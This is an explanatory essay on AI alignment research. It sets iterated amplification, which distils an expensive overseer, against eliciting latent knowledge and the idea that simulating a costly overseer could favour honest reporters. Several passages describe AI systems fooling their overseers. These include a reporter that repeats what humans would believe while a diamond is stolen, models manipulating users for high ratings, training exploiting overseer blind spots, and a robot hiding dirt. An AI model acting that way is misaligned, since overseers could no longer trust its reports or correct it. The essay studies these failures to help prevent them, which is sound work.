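# Iterated amplification and expensive overseers: can an overseer be cheap to distil yet costly to simulate?

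## What do the two strategies ask of an overseer?

Iterated amplification is a proposed way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has worked out, including things its human judges cannot see. Both belong to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Both also depend heavily on the overseer, which produces the labels or rewards a model is trained on. The overseer may be a person, a person with AI helpers, or another model.

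Training adjusts a model's internal settings, a little at a time, until its outputs match the overseer's labels or earn the overseer's rewards. If the overseer consistently makes the same mistake, training pushes the model towards it too.

### Why the overseer has to improve

Some tasks, such as playing Go, need no human judge because a computer can score them. Others, such as labelling photographs, need only an ordinary person. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses harder tasks that it describes as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, doing scientific research and securing a large computer network. One person can't do this work or take in enough of it to judge how well a machine is doing it. Developers can sometimes judge the work by its results, such as whether an economy grows, but each result takes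 years to arrive. So they tend to settle for something they can measure now, such as users' reported satisfaction. A model that optimizes hard for that measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

In 2018 this was mostly a worry about future systems. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compares people with current AI models at oversight. In the study, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items, some of which involved spotting unsafe plans or deceptive answers. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time, while an AI model working alone was right 65.3% of the time. The scores are close partly because the researchers chose tasks on which models still made many errors.

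The results with AI assistance are more worrying. On the questions the model gets wrong, where a human judge is most useful, unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time, while committees that saw three candidate answers from a model were right only 20.6% of the time. Accuracy was similarly low, at 21.8% compared with 36.2%, when a model split the task into parts and usually filled in the answers for people to check. These comparisons are observational, and the raters came from an online pool, so the exact figures may not carry over to specialists. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a person with an AI assistant is a better overseer than a person alone.

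Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. The literature on it is large, but its methods have so far seen little use in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### Amplification, distillation and amortization

Amplification makes an overseer more capable by letting it consult many copies of the current model. Suppose someone wants to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The overseer can break that question into smaller ones, give each to a copy of the model along with the relevant pages, and combine the answers without reading the whole document.

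Distillation trains a model to give the same answers as another system while using much less compute. In iterated amplification, that other system is the person together with all the copies, and each newly distilled model supplies better copies for the next round. The trained model doesn't have to work through the same smaller questions. Christiano and colleagues expected it to learn another way to reach the answer, and treated the original division into smaller questions as a temporary aid.

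The usual explanation for why a model might manage this with little computation is amortization, which means doing the computation once, in training, so that a learned shortcut can later replace the full reasoning. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, illustrate the idea with a puzzle picture made of blotches that most people cannot make out at first. Once they have found the dalmatian in it, they see the dog immediately on every later viewing. Machines can do something similar with problems that are related but not identical. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) gives the example of estimating carbon dioxide levels from measured spectra. Solving a physics model afresh for every spectrum takes an excessive amount of computing at scale, while a trained neural network gives quick and accurate estimates with far less.

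In chess, a more everyday case, a strong player often sees at a glance what once took long calculation. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) showed 63 players, ranging from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, positions for five seconds each and asked which side was better. Although five seconds leaves little time to calculate, the stronger players judged more accurately, and skill accounted for 44% of the variance in error.

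But the glance does not replace all of the calculation. Grandmasters have spent decades amortizing chess, and they still play better when they have time to think. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared the play of twenty grandmasters at standard speed (about three minutes a move) and at blitz speed (about seven and a half seconds a move). A chess program flagged 20% of their moves as mistakes at standard speed and 27% at blitz. The mistakes were also bigger at blitz, so the average loss per move nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.38 of a pawn.

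The chess results help to separate two amounts of computation that are easy to confuse. An overseer's *running compute* is the computation needed to carry out its reasoning on one question. Its *prediction compute* is the least computation a trained model needs to match the overseer's answers on a given set of questions, to a given error rate. Three minutes of thought about a move counts as running compute. If a quick look usually leads to the same move, the prediction compute is much lower, provided that occasional blunders are acceptable. Matching nearly every move, including the hard ones, may take more than a quick look. So it makes little sense to call an overseer's prediction compute high or low without specifying the questions and the accuracy required.

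### The diamond in the SmartVault

Iterated amplification is meant to supply good answers for a model to learn from. Eliciting latent knowledge addresses a different problem, where the model has already worked out the right answer but may not output it. Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out and uses internally, whether or not it appears in the model's output.

The standard illustration, from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), is a building called the SmartVault that guards a diamond. It has a camera and so many moving parts that no person could operate them all, so an AI system does it. The system relies on a *predictor*, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose forecast video looks good by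 human standards.

A video can look good even if the diamond has been stolen. Suppose that in one plan the vault's doors trap the robber and the diamond stays put, while in another the robber leaves with the diamond and the camera keeps showing a picture of it. If the two forecast videos are identical, people who see only the videos will rate the plans equally, and the plans may be far too complicated for anyone to check by hand.

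The predictor is better placed because it presumably had to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation to forecast correctly that the camera would show a diamond after the theft. This argument is about an imaginary machine, but research on real models gives it some support. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which still uses the vocabulary of the 2021 report, cites earlier work that recovered truth-related information from models' internal activity without labels for what was true.

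Developers can then add a *reporter*, a part trained to answer questions using the information inside the predictor. A truthful answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would be enough to rule out the bad plan. Training the reporter requires questions with reliable answers, so developers use easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is clumsy, and a person watching the video can tell what happened. They hope that a reporter that answers correctly on the easy cases will also do so on the hard ones.

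At least two different kinds of reporter would pass that training. A *direct translator* answers from the predictor's own knowledge. This can take some computation, because the predictor need not store anything labelled "diamond in vault". In one example from Christiano and colleagues, the predictor records what is at every point in space, and the translator has to search those points for the diamond and convert its location into a human description such as "inside the SmartVault" or "in a robber's pack". A *human simulator* works out what the overseer would believe after watching the forecast video and gives that as its answer.

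One example shows how the two reporters can agree at first and then disagree. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a robber who puts up a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. Suppose the robber tries this ten times, taking one second to put up the screen on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. The camera records the screen going up on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth the screen goes up entirely between two frames.

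Suppose the training set includes the first nine attempts, in which a person watching can see the trick and labels the diamond as gone. The direct translator answers "No, the diamond is not there" because the predictor has registered the theft. The human simulator also answers "No", because a person watching would say so. Since their answers are the same, they have the same loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, so these labels don't favour either one.

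On the tenth attempt the direct translator still answers "No", since the diamond has gone and the predictor has that information. The human simulator switches to "Yes", because a person would now see an ordinary room with a diamond in it. The reporter was meant to catch this case. With a human simulator as the reporter, the search would still favour plans that fool the camera, and both the video and the reporter's answer would falsely reassure people.

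Training might also favour the human simulator. Christiano gave two reasons for this in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), which calls the honest reporter the "intended" policy and the human simulator the "instrumental" policy. If people make predictable errors in their labels, a reporter that copies the errors gets a lower loss than one that tells the truth. And a model that already has to predict people for other purposes can reuse that ability, whereas it may have to learn something new to translate its own knowledge into human language.

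### Expense as a help and a hindrance

A better overseer may not solve this problem, because a reporter could still learn to predict what the overseer believes. With a team of AI helpers, the person watching the video might find the screen on the tenth attempt, but the label would then record what the person and the helpers believe. A reporter that predicts those beliefs is still called a human simulator, even when the overseer includes AI.

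Christiano and colleagues considered this reply and argued that the overseer could still fall behind the predictor, even if methods such as amplification produce capable and honest helpers. The predictor gets its knowledge directly from training, while the helpers have to extend human understanding through hypotheses, experiments and explanations that people can follow. For some kinds of knowledge, that could take far more computation. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Developers can't simply supply however much extra computation the helpers need, because if a safe training method takes many more resources than an unsafe one, somebody will probably use the unsafe one. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted a method that meets the requirement of *competitiveness*,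 meaning that it takes few more resources than the unsafe method it replaces.

If better labels cannot be relied on to separate the two reporters, something else has to make training favour the direct translator. One candidate is a penalty on computation. The human simulator has to reproduce the overseer's reasoning, or find a substitute for it, while the direct translator can use work the predictor has already done. An overseer with many AI helpers does a lot of reasoning, so simulating it might take a very large amount of computation. The *expense defence* is the hope that simulating the overseer takes enough computation for training to favour the direct translator over the human simulator.

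The two strategies are in tension. Iterated amplification needs the overseer's answers to be predictable with little compute, because otherwise no low-compute model could learn to give them. The expense defence seems to require that simulating the overseer take a lot of compute. But a low-compute model that reliably predicts what the overseer would say looks very much like a low-compute human simulator.

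Researchers disagree to some extent over the two strategies, since they can put more faith in stronger overseers or in honest reporters, but Paul Christiano helped to originate both. Christiano was first author of the 2018 amplification paper, written at OpenAI, and of the 2021 report on latent knowledge. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, describes Christiano as head of the Alignment Research Center, the organization behind that report. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, adds that Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

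Christiano kept amplification when he took up latent knowledge. The 2021 essay on the naive strategy says that something like iterated amplification is still necessary to keep a model from learning the instrumental policy. The two hopes therefore have to be compatible within one research programme, but it is not obvious that an overseer can take little compute to distil and a lot to simulate.

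## How does iterated amplification turn an expensive overseer into a cheap model?

Iterated amplification limits compute by never running the most expensive version of the overseer. After enough rounds of amplification and distillation, the model substitutes for a huge team of people that nobody had to assemble.

### One round of training

In the 2018 amplification paper, Christiano and colleagues call the expert H and the model in training X. The amplified overseer is H working with several copies of X. In everyday terms, one of their test problems has 64 rooms, each with a sign pointing to a room, and no two signs point to the same one. The task is to find where a visitor who starts in room 3 ends up after following 50 signs.

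H could follow all 50 signs, but can instead ask a copy of X which room you reach by following 25 signs from room 3. If the reply is room 40, H asks another copy which room you reach by following 25 signs from room 40, and gives the second reply as the final answer. Odd numbers leave one sign over, so 25 signs split into 12, 12 and 1.

Training runs four processes in parallel:

1. H answers questions with help from X, and the software records every subquestion, every reply and the final answer.
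2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H does at each point: which subquestion H asks next, and what H concludes from the replies.
3. H′ takes over H's part and answers many more questions with help from X. This time the software keeps only the original questions and the final answers.
4. X learns to produce the final answer from the question alone.

Developers use H′ to save the expert's time. It only has to learn to split questions and combine replies, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve whole problems. But developers have to keep updating it, because X's replies change during training and H′ has to predict how H would respond to the new ones.

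At first X's replies are random, but H can still answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then rely on X for the easy questions to answer slightly harder ones, which X learns next. In the room problem, X might learn to follow two or three signs, then up to seven, and eventually 50. The amplified overseer is only a little better than X at any point, but X can still learn from it, even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one.

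Once X has learned to answer questions about 50 signs, it can do so without breaking them into questions about 25 signs, and it may use heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues thought this freedom was important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering them together.

The room problem has a shortcut of this kind. A visitor who follows the signs for long enough always returns to the starting room. If the loop through room 3 contains seven rooms, then following 49 signs from room 3 leads back to it, so following 50 is the same as following one. H's method doesn't use loops, but a model that learned to use them could skip most of the work. The experiments measured whether X's answers were right, so we can't tell from them whether X used this shortcut. What a distilled model does internally will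 matter a good deal for the expense defence.

### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five problems, with a hard-coded algorithm in the role of H. Permutation powering is the room problem.

| Task | What X had to answer | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables? | 6,000 |
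| Wildcard search | What do the values of all entries that match a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many links separate two points in a network? | 24,000 |

For comparison, they also trained models by ordinary supervised learning, which means training a model to reproduce correct answers. Amplification didn't use those answers. H could look up single facts, such as where one sign points, but had to work out everything else by splitting questions and combining answers. The aim was therefore only to match supervised learning, which amplification did on all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown.

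Amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to the expert, H, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. X still trained on a very large number of answers, but H′ and X generated them without H.

Amplification used about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning because it also had to generate the answers X learned from. The software called X and H′ between three and ten times each to produce one answer, then trained X on that answer about ten times before discarding it. Producing the answers therefore took about as much computation as learning from them. If X had trained on each answer only once, producing the answers would have taken most of the computation.

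These are good results for a first test, but the test was easy because a hard-coded H always splits a question correctly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks. The experiments also do not show that a model could learn the messier way people would do it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, says that using a real person would have introduced complications and that the team planned to do so later.

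The paper's example of a realistic task is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. H might ask about each design's cost, usefulness and risks. The cost question splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Unlike in the room problem, H also has to decide how much disruption is acceptable for a given saving, and there is no correct answer to look up. X has to learn these value judgements from how H combines the replies.

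Training questions were also easy to choose in the experiments. X can only help with subquestions that resemble its training questions, and the researchers could pick a range of questions that included all the subquestions. In the transit case, somebody would have to make sure that X was also trained to estimate interest rates and waiting times, and to answer whatever else H turned out to ask.

A bigger limitation for distillation is that all five tasks have efficient direct solutions, which the researchers pretended not to know. The supervised models also showed that a network could learn to give the right answers without working through the subquestions, so prediction required little compute from the start. The experiments are evidence that amplification can find a low-compute model when one exists, but not that one exists for comparing transit systems.

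### How the compute adds up

Suppose that every question splits into ten subquestions, and count each question that a person or model answers as one step. A question with one level of subquestions takes 11 steps, and a question with two levels takes 111. With six levels below the first question, the total is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 steps.

If each question has *b* subquestions and there are *d* levels below the first, the full tree has (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1) steps. Each extra level multiplies the number of steps by roughly *b*.

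Iterated amplification can approximate this tree in seven rounds. In the first round, X learns the answers that H gives without help. In the second, it learns the answers that H gives with the help of ten copies of the first model, and so on. (The 2018 experiments blended the rounds into one continuous process, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with separate ones.)

| Round | Steps in the full tree that X approximates | Steps to produce one training answer | Steps for the trained X to answer |
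|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 111 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,111 | 11 | 1 |
| 5 | 11,111 | 11 | 1 |
| 6 | 111,111 | 11 | 1 |
| 7 | 1,111,111 | 11 | 1 |

Producing one training answer in each of the seven rounds takes 67 steps in total. With 10,000 questions per round, the total would be 670,000 steps, fewer than running the full tree once. This leaves out the computation for training X, which doesn't grow with the size of the tree as long as X stays the same size and needs no more examples.

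"Overseer" can refer to two things. One is a person with ten copies of X, which developers consult in round seven and which takes 11 steps. The other is the full tree, whose judgement they hope to reproduce, and the compute needed to run it grows about tenfold with every round.

The savings depend on the last column of the table. A step by X has to take about as much compute in round seven as in round one. If X had to double in size every round to keep up with the overseer, it would be 64 times its original size by round seven and more than 500,000 times by round twenty. If X had to grow tenfold every round, distillation would save almost no compute, since one answer from X would take nearly as much as the whole tree.

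So the method requires that the compute needed to predict the tree's answers stay nearly flat while the compute needed to run the tree grows exponentially. In the 2018 experiments, the model X used the same number of layers for easy and hard questions, and that was enough. It's much less clear that a model of fixed size could predict the tree's answers to open-ended questions, although game-playing networks that work both with and without search provide some evidence that it could.

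Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, also argues that the method will be too expensive to compete unless the model can significantly compress what the overseer does. The overseer is at least as capable as the system whose answers X learned to imitate, but if X compresses those answers well, it could become more capable than that system. The overseer might then struggle to check X for deception or other dangerous behaviour.

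The table also doesn't account for mistakes. In the 2018 experiments, X was always less accurate than the amplified overseer it was copying. The overseer was slightly less accurate than X had been on questions one level easier, because it needed several correct replies at once.

With ten subquestions, small errors could compound quickly. Suppose X is right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and H needs all ten answers to be correct. The amplified overseer will be right about 90% of the time. If the next X copies that overseer exactly, the next amplified overseer will be right only about 37% of the time.

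This calculation is pessimistic. Random mistakes have no pattern for X to learn, so training may remove some of them. H can also ask three copies of X each subquestion and take the majority answer, which would reduce a 1% error rate to about 0.03%. But this triples the number of calls and only works if the copies make different mistakes, and copies of the same model may well make the same ones.

### Learning by imitation

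In the 2018 experiments, X learned by imitating the overseer's answers. It could instead learn from approval, where X proposes an answer, the overseer rates it, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards rather than from examples.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) compares the two. In a comment on the post, Christiano said that reinforcement learning is usually the intended method of distillation. The 2018 paper likewise predicts that many important applications will use learned rewards. The experiments therefore tested the version that interested Christiano less.

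William_S argued that with perfect distillation and unlimited compute, imitation and approval would both lead X to give whichever answer the overseer rates highest. This holds for the post's version of imitation, where the overseer tries many possible answers and X copies the best one. But the commenters Wei Dai and Rohin Shah pointed out that this version is already close to reinforcement learning. An overseer worried about safety might search through only a few answers, and a model that simply imitates the overseer would inherit this caution.

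The main attraction of imitation is that we have a better idea of what it would produce. Hubinger works out that a perfect imitator would converge to an enormous tree of people consulting other people. Whether such a tree would give good and safe answers is a hard question, but it is at least a question about people. The result assumes infinite data, infinite training time and an infinitely large model, so it is less reassuring for a project that aims to produce a small model.

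Imitation also works poorly when the overseer can do things that the model can't. A chess beginner who copies a grandmaster's sacrifice but cannot calculate the follow-up just loses a piece. A dull defensive move would have been better for the beginner, but the grandmaster had no reason to play it and so never demonstrated it. Amplification is likely to make this problem worse because it is meant to make the overseer more capable than the model. The overseer could give simpler answers, but it would need to know what the model can do.

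### Learning by approval

Approval handles the chess case better than imitation because the grandmaster can give the beginner's dull move a good rating, even though the grandmaster would have played something else. X can give any answer that the overseer rates highly and no longer has to match the overseer's own. When there are many good answers, this could take less compute.

Hubinger thinks that training on approval might also produce more capable models than imitation, because people can often recognize a good idea they would not have come up with. William_S adds that training on approval may be faster when the human examples are poor or hard to reproduce exactly. With good human examples, imitation may be faster, because the model doesn't have to find good answers by trial and error.

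Wei Dai objected in the same discussion that a highly rated answer need not be a good one. If the overseer has blind spots, a model that tries enough answers will eventually find one that exploits them. Because that answer gets a high rating, training makes it more likely, and in time the model gives it regularly. This can happen through trial and error, without any planning by the model.

William_S agreed and suggested two possible solutions. The overseer could examine answers more carefully as the model tries more of them, or it could reject anything doubtful, even though this would lose some good answers. William_S said that neither idea had been worked out. The first would also require more resources for the overseer during training, when its resource use already matters a great deal.

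### The price of consulting the overseer

Developers don't need the overseer to run the deployed model, but they still need it during training. Under imitation, they can reuse the overseer's answers, and the 2018 experiments reused each one about ten times. Under approval, every new answer X produces needs a new rating, and training may require millions of answers.

Suppose the overseer takes ten times as much compute as the policy, the model whose behaviour it rates. If the overseer rates everything the policy does, the two together use eleven times as much compute as the policy alone. For the overseer to use less compute in total than the policy, developers have to consult it on fewer than a tenth of the policy's attempts. If they consult it on one attempt in a hundred, it adds only 10%.

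An overseer with ten copies of X is already in this range, before counting the person's time. A tenfold slowdown is hard to accept when competing developers use a reward that is quick to compute and have no such overseer to run, though it might be acceptable if the only alternative were to give up reinforcement learning.

Developers could get around this with *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the model receives a reward for only a small fraction of its attempts but still has to do well on all of them. The simplest approach ignores the unrated attempts, but then the model learns very slowly. A better approach trains a second model to predict the overseer's ratings and uses those predictions whenever the overseer isn't available.

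Suppose a cleaning robot's owner could spend hours inspecting each room but would rather not. After a few full inspections, the robot may learn that asking the owner "Is the room clean?" gives nearly the same result. Later it may learn that checking for visible dirt is usually good enough. Sweeping the mess under the rug would pass the dirt check but fail a full inspection, so in principle occasional full inspections should discourage it.

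How well random inspection works depends on how often the robot hides a mess. If it hides one in a thousand cleanings, and the owner inspects one cleaning in a hundred at random, the owner will find a hidden mess about once every 100,000 cleanings. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* recommends focusing human attention on the cases likely to be most informative instead of a random sample. That should help, provided there is some way to tell which cleanings are likely to involve a hidden mess.

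Some evidence suggests that a small amount of human feedback can be enough to train an agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the usual reward function. Instead, non-experts compared pairs of short segments of behaviour, giving feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment. But an ordinary person could make these judgements unaided. Predicting an amplified overseer's ratings may take many more examples, because those ratings could depend on considerations that no short clip would show.

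Rewards can also be scarce for other reasons. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* considers robots that keep learning after deployment, where the reward might depend on the unknown position of an object or on the user's emotional state. Spending more money wouldn't make those rewards available. An expensive overseer is a slightly easier problem, because developers can choose when to consult it.

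Approval therefore still requires a way to predict the overseer with little compute. If developers can't ask the overseer about every answer, a model that takes less compute to run has to predict what the overseer would have said. X does this under imitation, while the model that predicts the ratings does most of it under approval with few ratings.

### What distillation has to assume

For distillation to work at a competitive price, all of the following need to be true:

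- **A small enough model exists.** On the questions that matter, some affordable model can match the overseer's answers, or find answers that the overseer rates highly, with an acceptable error rate.
- **Its size stays nearly constant.** The compute that X needs must grow far more slowly than the tree, round after round.
- **Training can find the model.** A shortcut may exist without training ever discovering it, or without enough examples to learn it from.
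- **The training questions cover the subquestions.** X has to be reliable on whatever H asks along the way, as well as on the questions that users care about.
- **Errors don't build up.** Each round has to correct mistakes at least as fast as the next one multiplies them.
- **A few consultations are enough.** Developers must be able to predict the overseer's judgement in the many cases where they can't afford to ask for it.
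- **The training signal suits the model.** Imitation requires a model that can do what the overseer demonstrates, and approval requires an overseer that the model cannot learn to fool.

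## Why might an expensive overseer discourage simulation?

The direct translator and the human simulator fit correct labels equally well, so which one training produces depends on something other than their answers. Training tends to favour some models over others that fit the data equally well, and researchers often describe this as a preference for simplicity. Developers can also add preferences, such as a penalty on computation.

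In 2021, Christiano explored two ways an expensive overseer could matter. An early proposal relied on it taking longer to *describe* an overseer with AI helpers than an unaided person. In a report published that December, Christiano and colleagues put more hope in it taking longer to *simulate* such an overseer.

### Counting the bits

The early proposal describes a hypothetical model that watches video of recent events and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Suppose the model predicts that somebody will blackmail Alice tomorrow. A direct translator would mention the blackmail when asked, but a human simulator might not, because the people who write the labels may never find out about it.

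Christiano compared such models by the number of bits needed to specify them. Each extra bit halves the chance of picking a given model at random, so a training process biased toward simple models will favor the one that takes fewer bits to specify.

In Christiano's toy example, the model's picture of the world takes about a trillion bits. A human simulator takes only 1,000 bits more, because the picture already contains people and the simulator only has to find the ones who write the labels. The direct translator takes 10,000 bits more, because it needs rules for putting the model's knowledge into human language. The 9,000-bit difference makes the simulator 2^9,000 times as likely as the translator, even though 9,000 bits is tiny next to a trillion.

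Developers could respond by improving the labels. A simple labelling process asks a person at the scene what happened. A more complex process gathers camera footage, accounts from many people and computer records, then works out the answer with AI help, perhaps through amplification. Developers could train on questions that the simple process gets right, plus perhaps a tenth as many where it makes a mistake that the complex process catches.

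A reporter that simulates the simple process would get the added questions wrong, so training would rule it out. But a reporter that simulates the complex process would get them all right. If that reporter takes 2,000 bits, it is still 8,000 bits shorter than the translator.

### How the translator could recover its bits

Christiano's solution starts from the fact that the translator repeats information in the model's picture of the world. That picture includes people who speak a human language, and the translator contains rules for using the same language. A model that already had these rules could use them to fill in how people talk.

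The proposal therefore gives the model two outputs, or heads. In the intended version, one head is the direct translator and the other simulates the simple labelling process. An idealized training process would then have two steps:

1. Choose both heads and part of the picture of the world, leaving out how people answer questions.
2. Fill in the rest at random, and keep only the versions in which the two heads agree on the questions that the simple process gets right.

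Most ways of filling in the people would have them talking nonsense, and their answers wouldn't match the translator's. If only one way in 2^10,000 produces a match, requiring a match supplies 10,000 bits that the model would otherwise have had to specify. If the first step covers half the picture of the world, it takes *N*/2 + 11,000 bits and the second takes *N*/2 − 10,000, for a total of *N* + 1,000. The bits saved in the second step offset those added by the translator, so the pair takes no more bits than the simple simulator did alone.

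The main combinations compare as follows. The first head gives the model's answers, so it has to get the harder questions right too.

| First head | Second head | Bits for both heads | Bits saved | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct translator | Simulates simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 1,000 |
| Direct translator | Simulates complex process | 12,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 2,000 |
| Simulates complex process | Simulates complex process | 2,000 | 0 | *N* + 2,000 |
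| Simulates complex process | Simulates simple process | At least 2,000 | Under 1,000 | Over *N* + 1,000 |
| Simulates simple process | Any | – | – | Fails the harder questions |

The fourth row depends on Christiano's guess that requiring the two labelling processes to agree would save few bits, because they usually give the same answer. If the requirement saved more than 1,000 bits, this dishonest pair would win.

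The translator's advantage in the table comes entirely from the 1,000 bits that separate the complex process from the simple one, and the overseer's expense matters because it may affect that difference. The complex process consults AI systems that may be as large as the model itself. A model can't run a full copy of even one system its own size, so it would need a trick for predicting what those systems would conclude together. Christiano thought specifying the trick might take extra bits, though not necessarily very many.

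Christiano's biggest worry was that simulating the simple process quickly enough might require equally complex tricks. If that simulator also took 2,000 bits, the best honest pair would take *N* + 2,000 bits, the same as simulating the complex process.

More generally, an expensive overseer may not take many bits to describe. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible continuation fits on a page or two, but no computer could finish running it. Likewise, an overseer that consults a million copies of a model could have a short description, especially if the model already contains most of the information its copies use.

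### Other models can use the same discount

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of work with Christiano on this proposal, begins with the question of whether the translator needs special help. A model that represents people already contains a good deal of information about language, which the translator may be able to reuse. But this would be difficult if the model represented people as collections of neurons. If it represented human reasoning more directly, the simplest way to reuse that reasoning might also copy people's mistakes.

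The post then describes quite a few rival models that could beat the two-headed one. The basic problem is that models other than translators can also get the discount. A model can impose any condition on the second step, and it needs only the bits that describe the condition.

If the first half of each training video is enough to predict the second half, a rival model could leave its whole picture of the world to the second step and require that picture to predict the second half correctly. This requirement might determine nearly everything about the world, including how people talk. Adding a translator would then save very little, and the rival could answer questions by simulating people.

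One possible repair is to apply the condition to every conceivable input instead of just the training data. That makes it harder for a rival to exploit regularities in the data, but nobody can answer every conceivable question, so the repaired version requires the heads to agree only when the person in the model should be able to understand the question. The model can then fill in a person who understands nothing, so that the requirement never applies. The post calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and describes it as basically fatal to that version.

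The totals in the table also omit the bits needed to specify which parts of the world the model should leave for the second step. The post has no satisfactory solution to this, and even a modest number of extra bits could use up a margin of 1,000.

These arguments concern an idealized training process, and real neural networks may be biased towards different solutions. But a defence with such a small margin needs more support than a toy calculation.

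### Adding a penalty

Christiano and colleagues took a more direct approach in December and considered penalties that developers could add to the reporter's training. Training would try to minimize

answer error + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If two reporters answer equally well, the one with the smaller penalty wins.

With a penalty on computation, a translator that makes more errors than the simulator can still win, provided that

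λ × (simulator's computation − translator's computation) > translator's error − simulator's error.

This matters if the labels contain mistakes that the simulator copies. But developers can't choose a very large λ, because the best reporter would then do almost no work. For example, it might answer "Yes" to everything.

The report first discusses penalizing the length of the reporter's description, before turning to computation. The human simulator must contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator needs only to encode how the predictor represents the things people ask about. Developers could widen this gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator would then need only a few concepts, but the simulator would still need the whole human model.

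This works if the predictor is fairly small, but a large predictor may represent the world very differently from how we do. Suppose it models the world as low-level physics and somebody asks how many people are in the room. The translator has to connect fields to atoms, atoms to molecules, molecules to solid objects and objects to people. Each layer makes the translator longer, while the model of how people think stays the same size.

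The report makes this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, but the people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still.

To determine whether an object is present, the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that forms it and check every cell. If the object contains twice as many cells, storing the pattern takes about twice the space and checking it takes about twice the time. The human simulator only needs a model of how such objects behave and what counts they produce, which grows more slowly with the object's size. Once the objects are large enough, the simulator is both shorter and faster than the translator.

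### Looking up the answer

A penalty on computation initially seems more promising, because the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to perform inference to reach a belief, even for a single simple question.

But looking up an answer also takes longer in a bigger predictor. If the predictor has 10^13 parts, the answer to almost any question may depend on so many of them that even a trivial operation on each takes a long time in total. Suppose the translator has to consult 0.1% of the parts, at one step each, while the human simulator always takes a million steps. The translator is faster if the predictor has 100 million parts, because it needs 100,000 steps, but with 10^13 parts it needs ten billion and is 10,000 times slower than the simulator.

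If the simulator's work stayed fixed, the penalty would always fail once the predictor was large enough. The expense defence therefore works only if the simulator's work grows at least as fast as the translator's.

Christiano and colleagues had a reason to think an expensive overseer might discourage simulation. Suppose developers ask one person to operate the vault and try to fool another, then use the operator's account of what happened as the label. Suppose also that the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover. The operator happens to think of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9. An observer who thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90 will find nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer will give the wrong answer.

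To match the operator's labels, the simulator has to act like an observer who checks all hundred flaws. If the operator has AI helpers, there may be thousands more to check, including some that no unaided person would have found. The report therefore describes a human simulator that "tries its best" at the overseer's reasoning. The simulator has to do more work when the overseer's cases are harder, so its work can increase as the overseer improves.

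The direct translator doesn't have to repeat the search, because a predictor that forecasts the video correctly has presumably already identified the flaw. A bigger predictor may solve more problems of this kind. The translator then has more parts to look through but can reuse the solutions, while the simulator has to do the extra reasoning itself.

### How much can the overseer spend?

In the online discussion of the report, a reader pointed out that better AI helpers should make the human simulator longer to describe as well as slower to run, and asked why the report relied only on the slowdown. The respondent agreed but gave two reasons to expect more from the slowdown. First, the best human understanding of the world may only get so complicated, whereas developers can plausibly keep producing problems that take more computation. Second, the helpers would probably share most of their parameters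 with the predictor, so describing them might take few extra bits.

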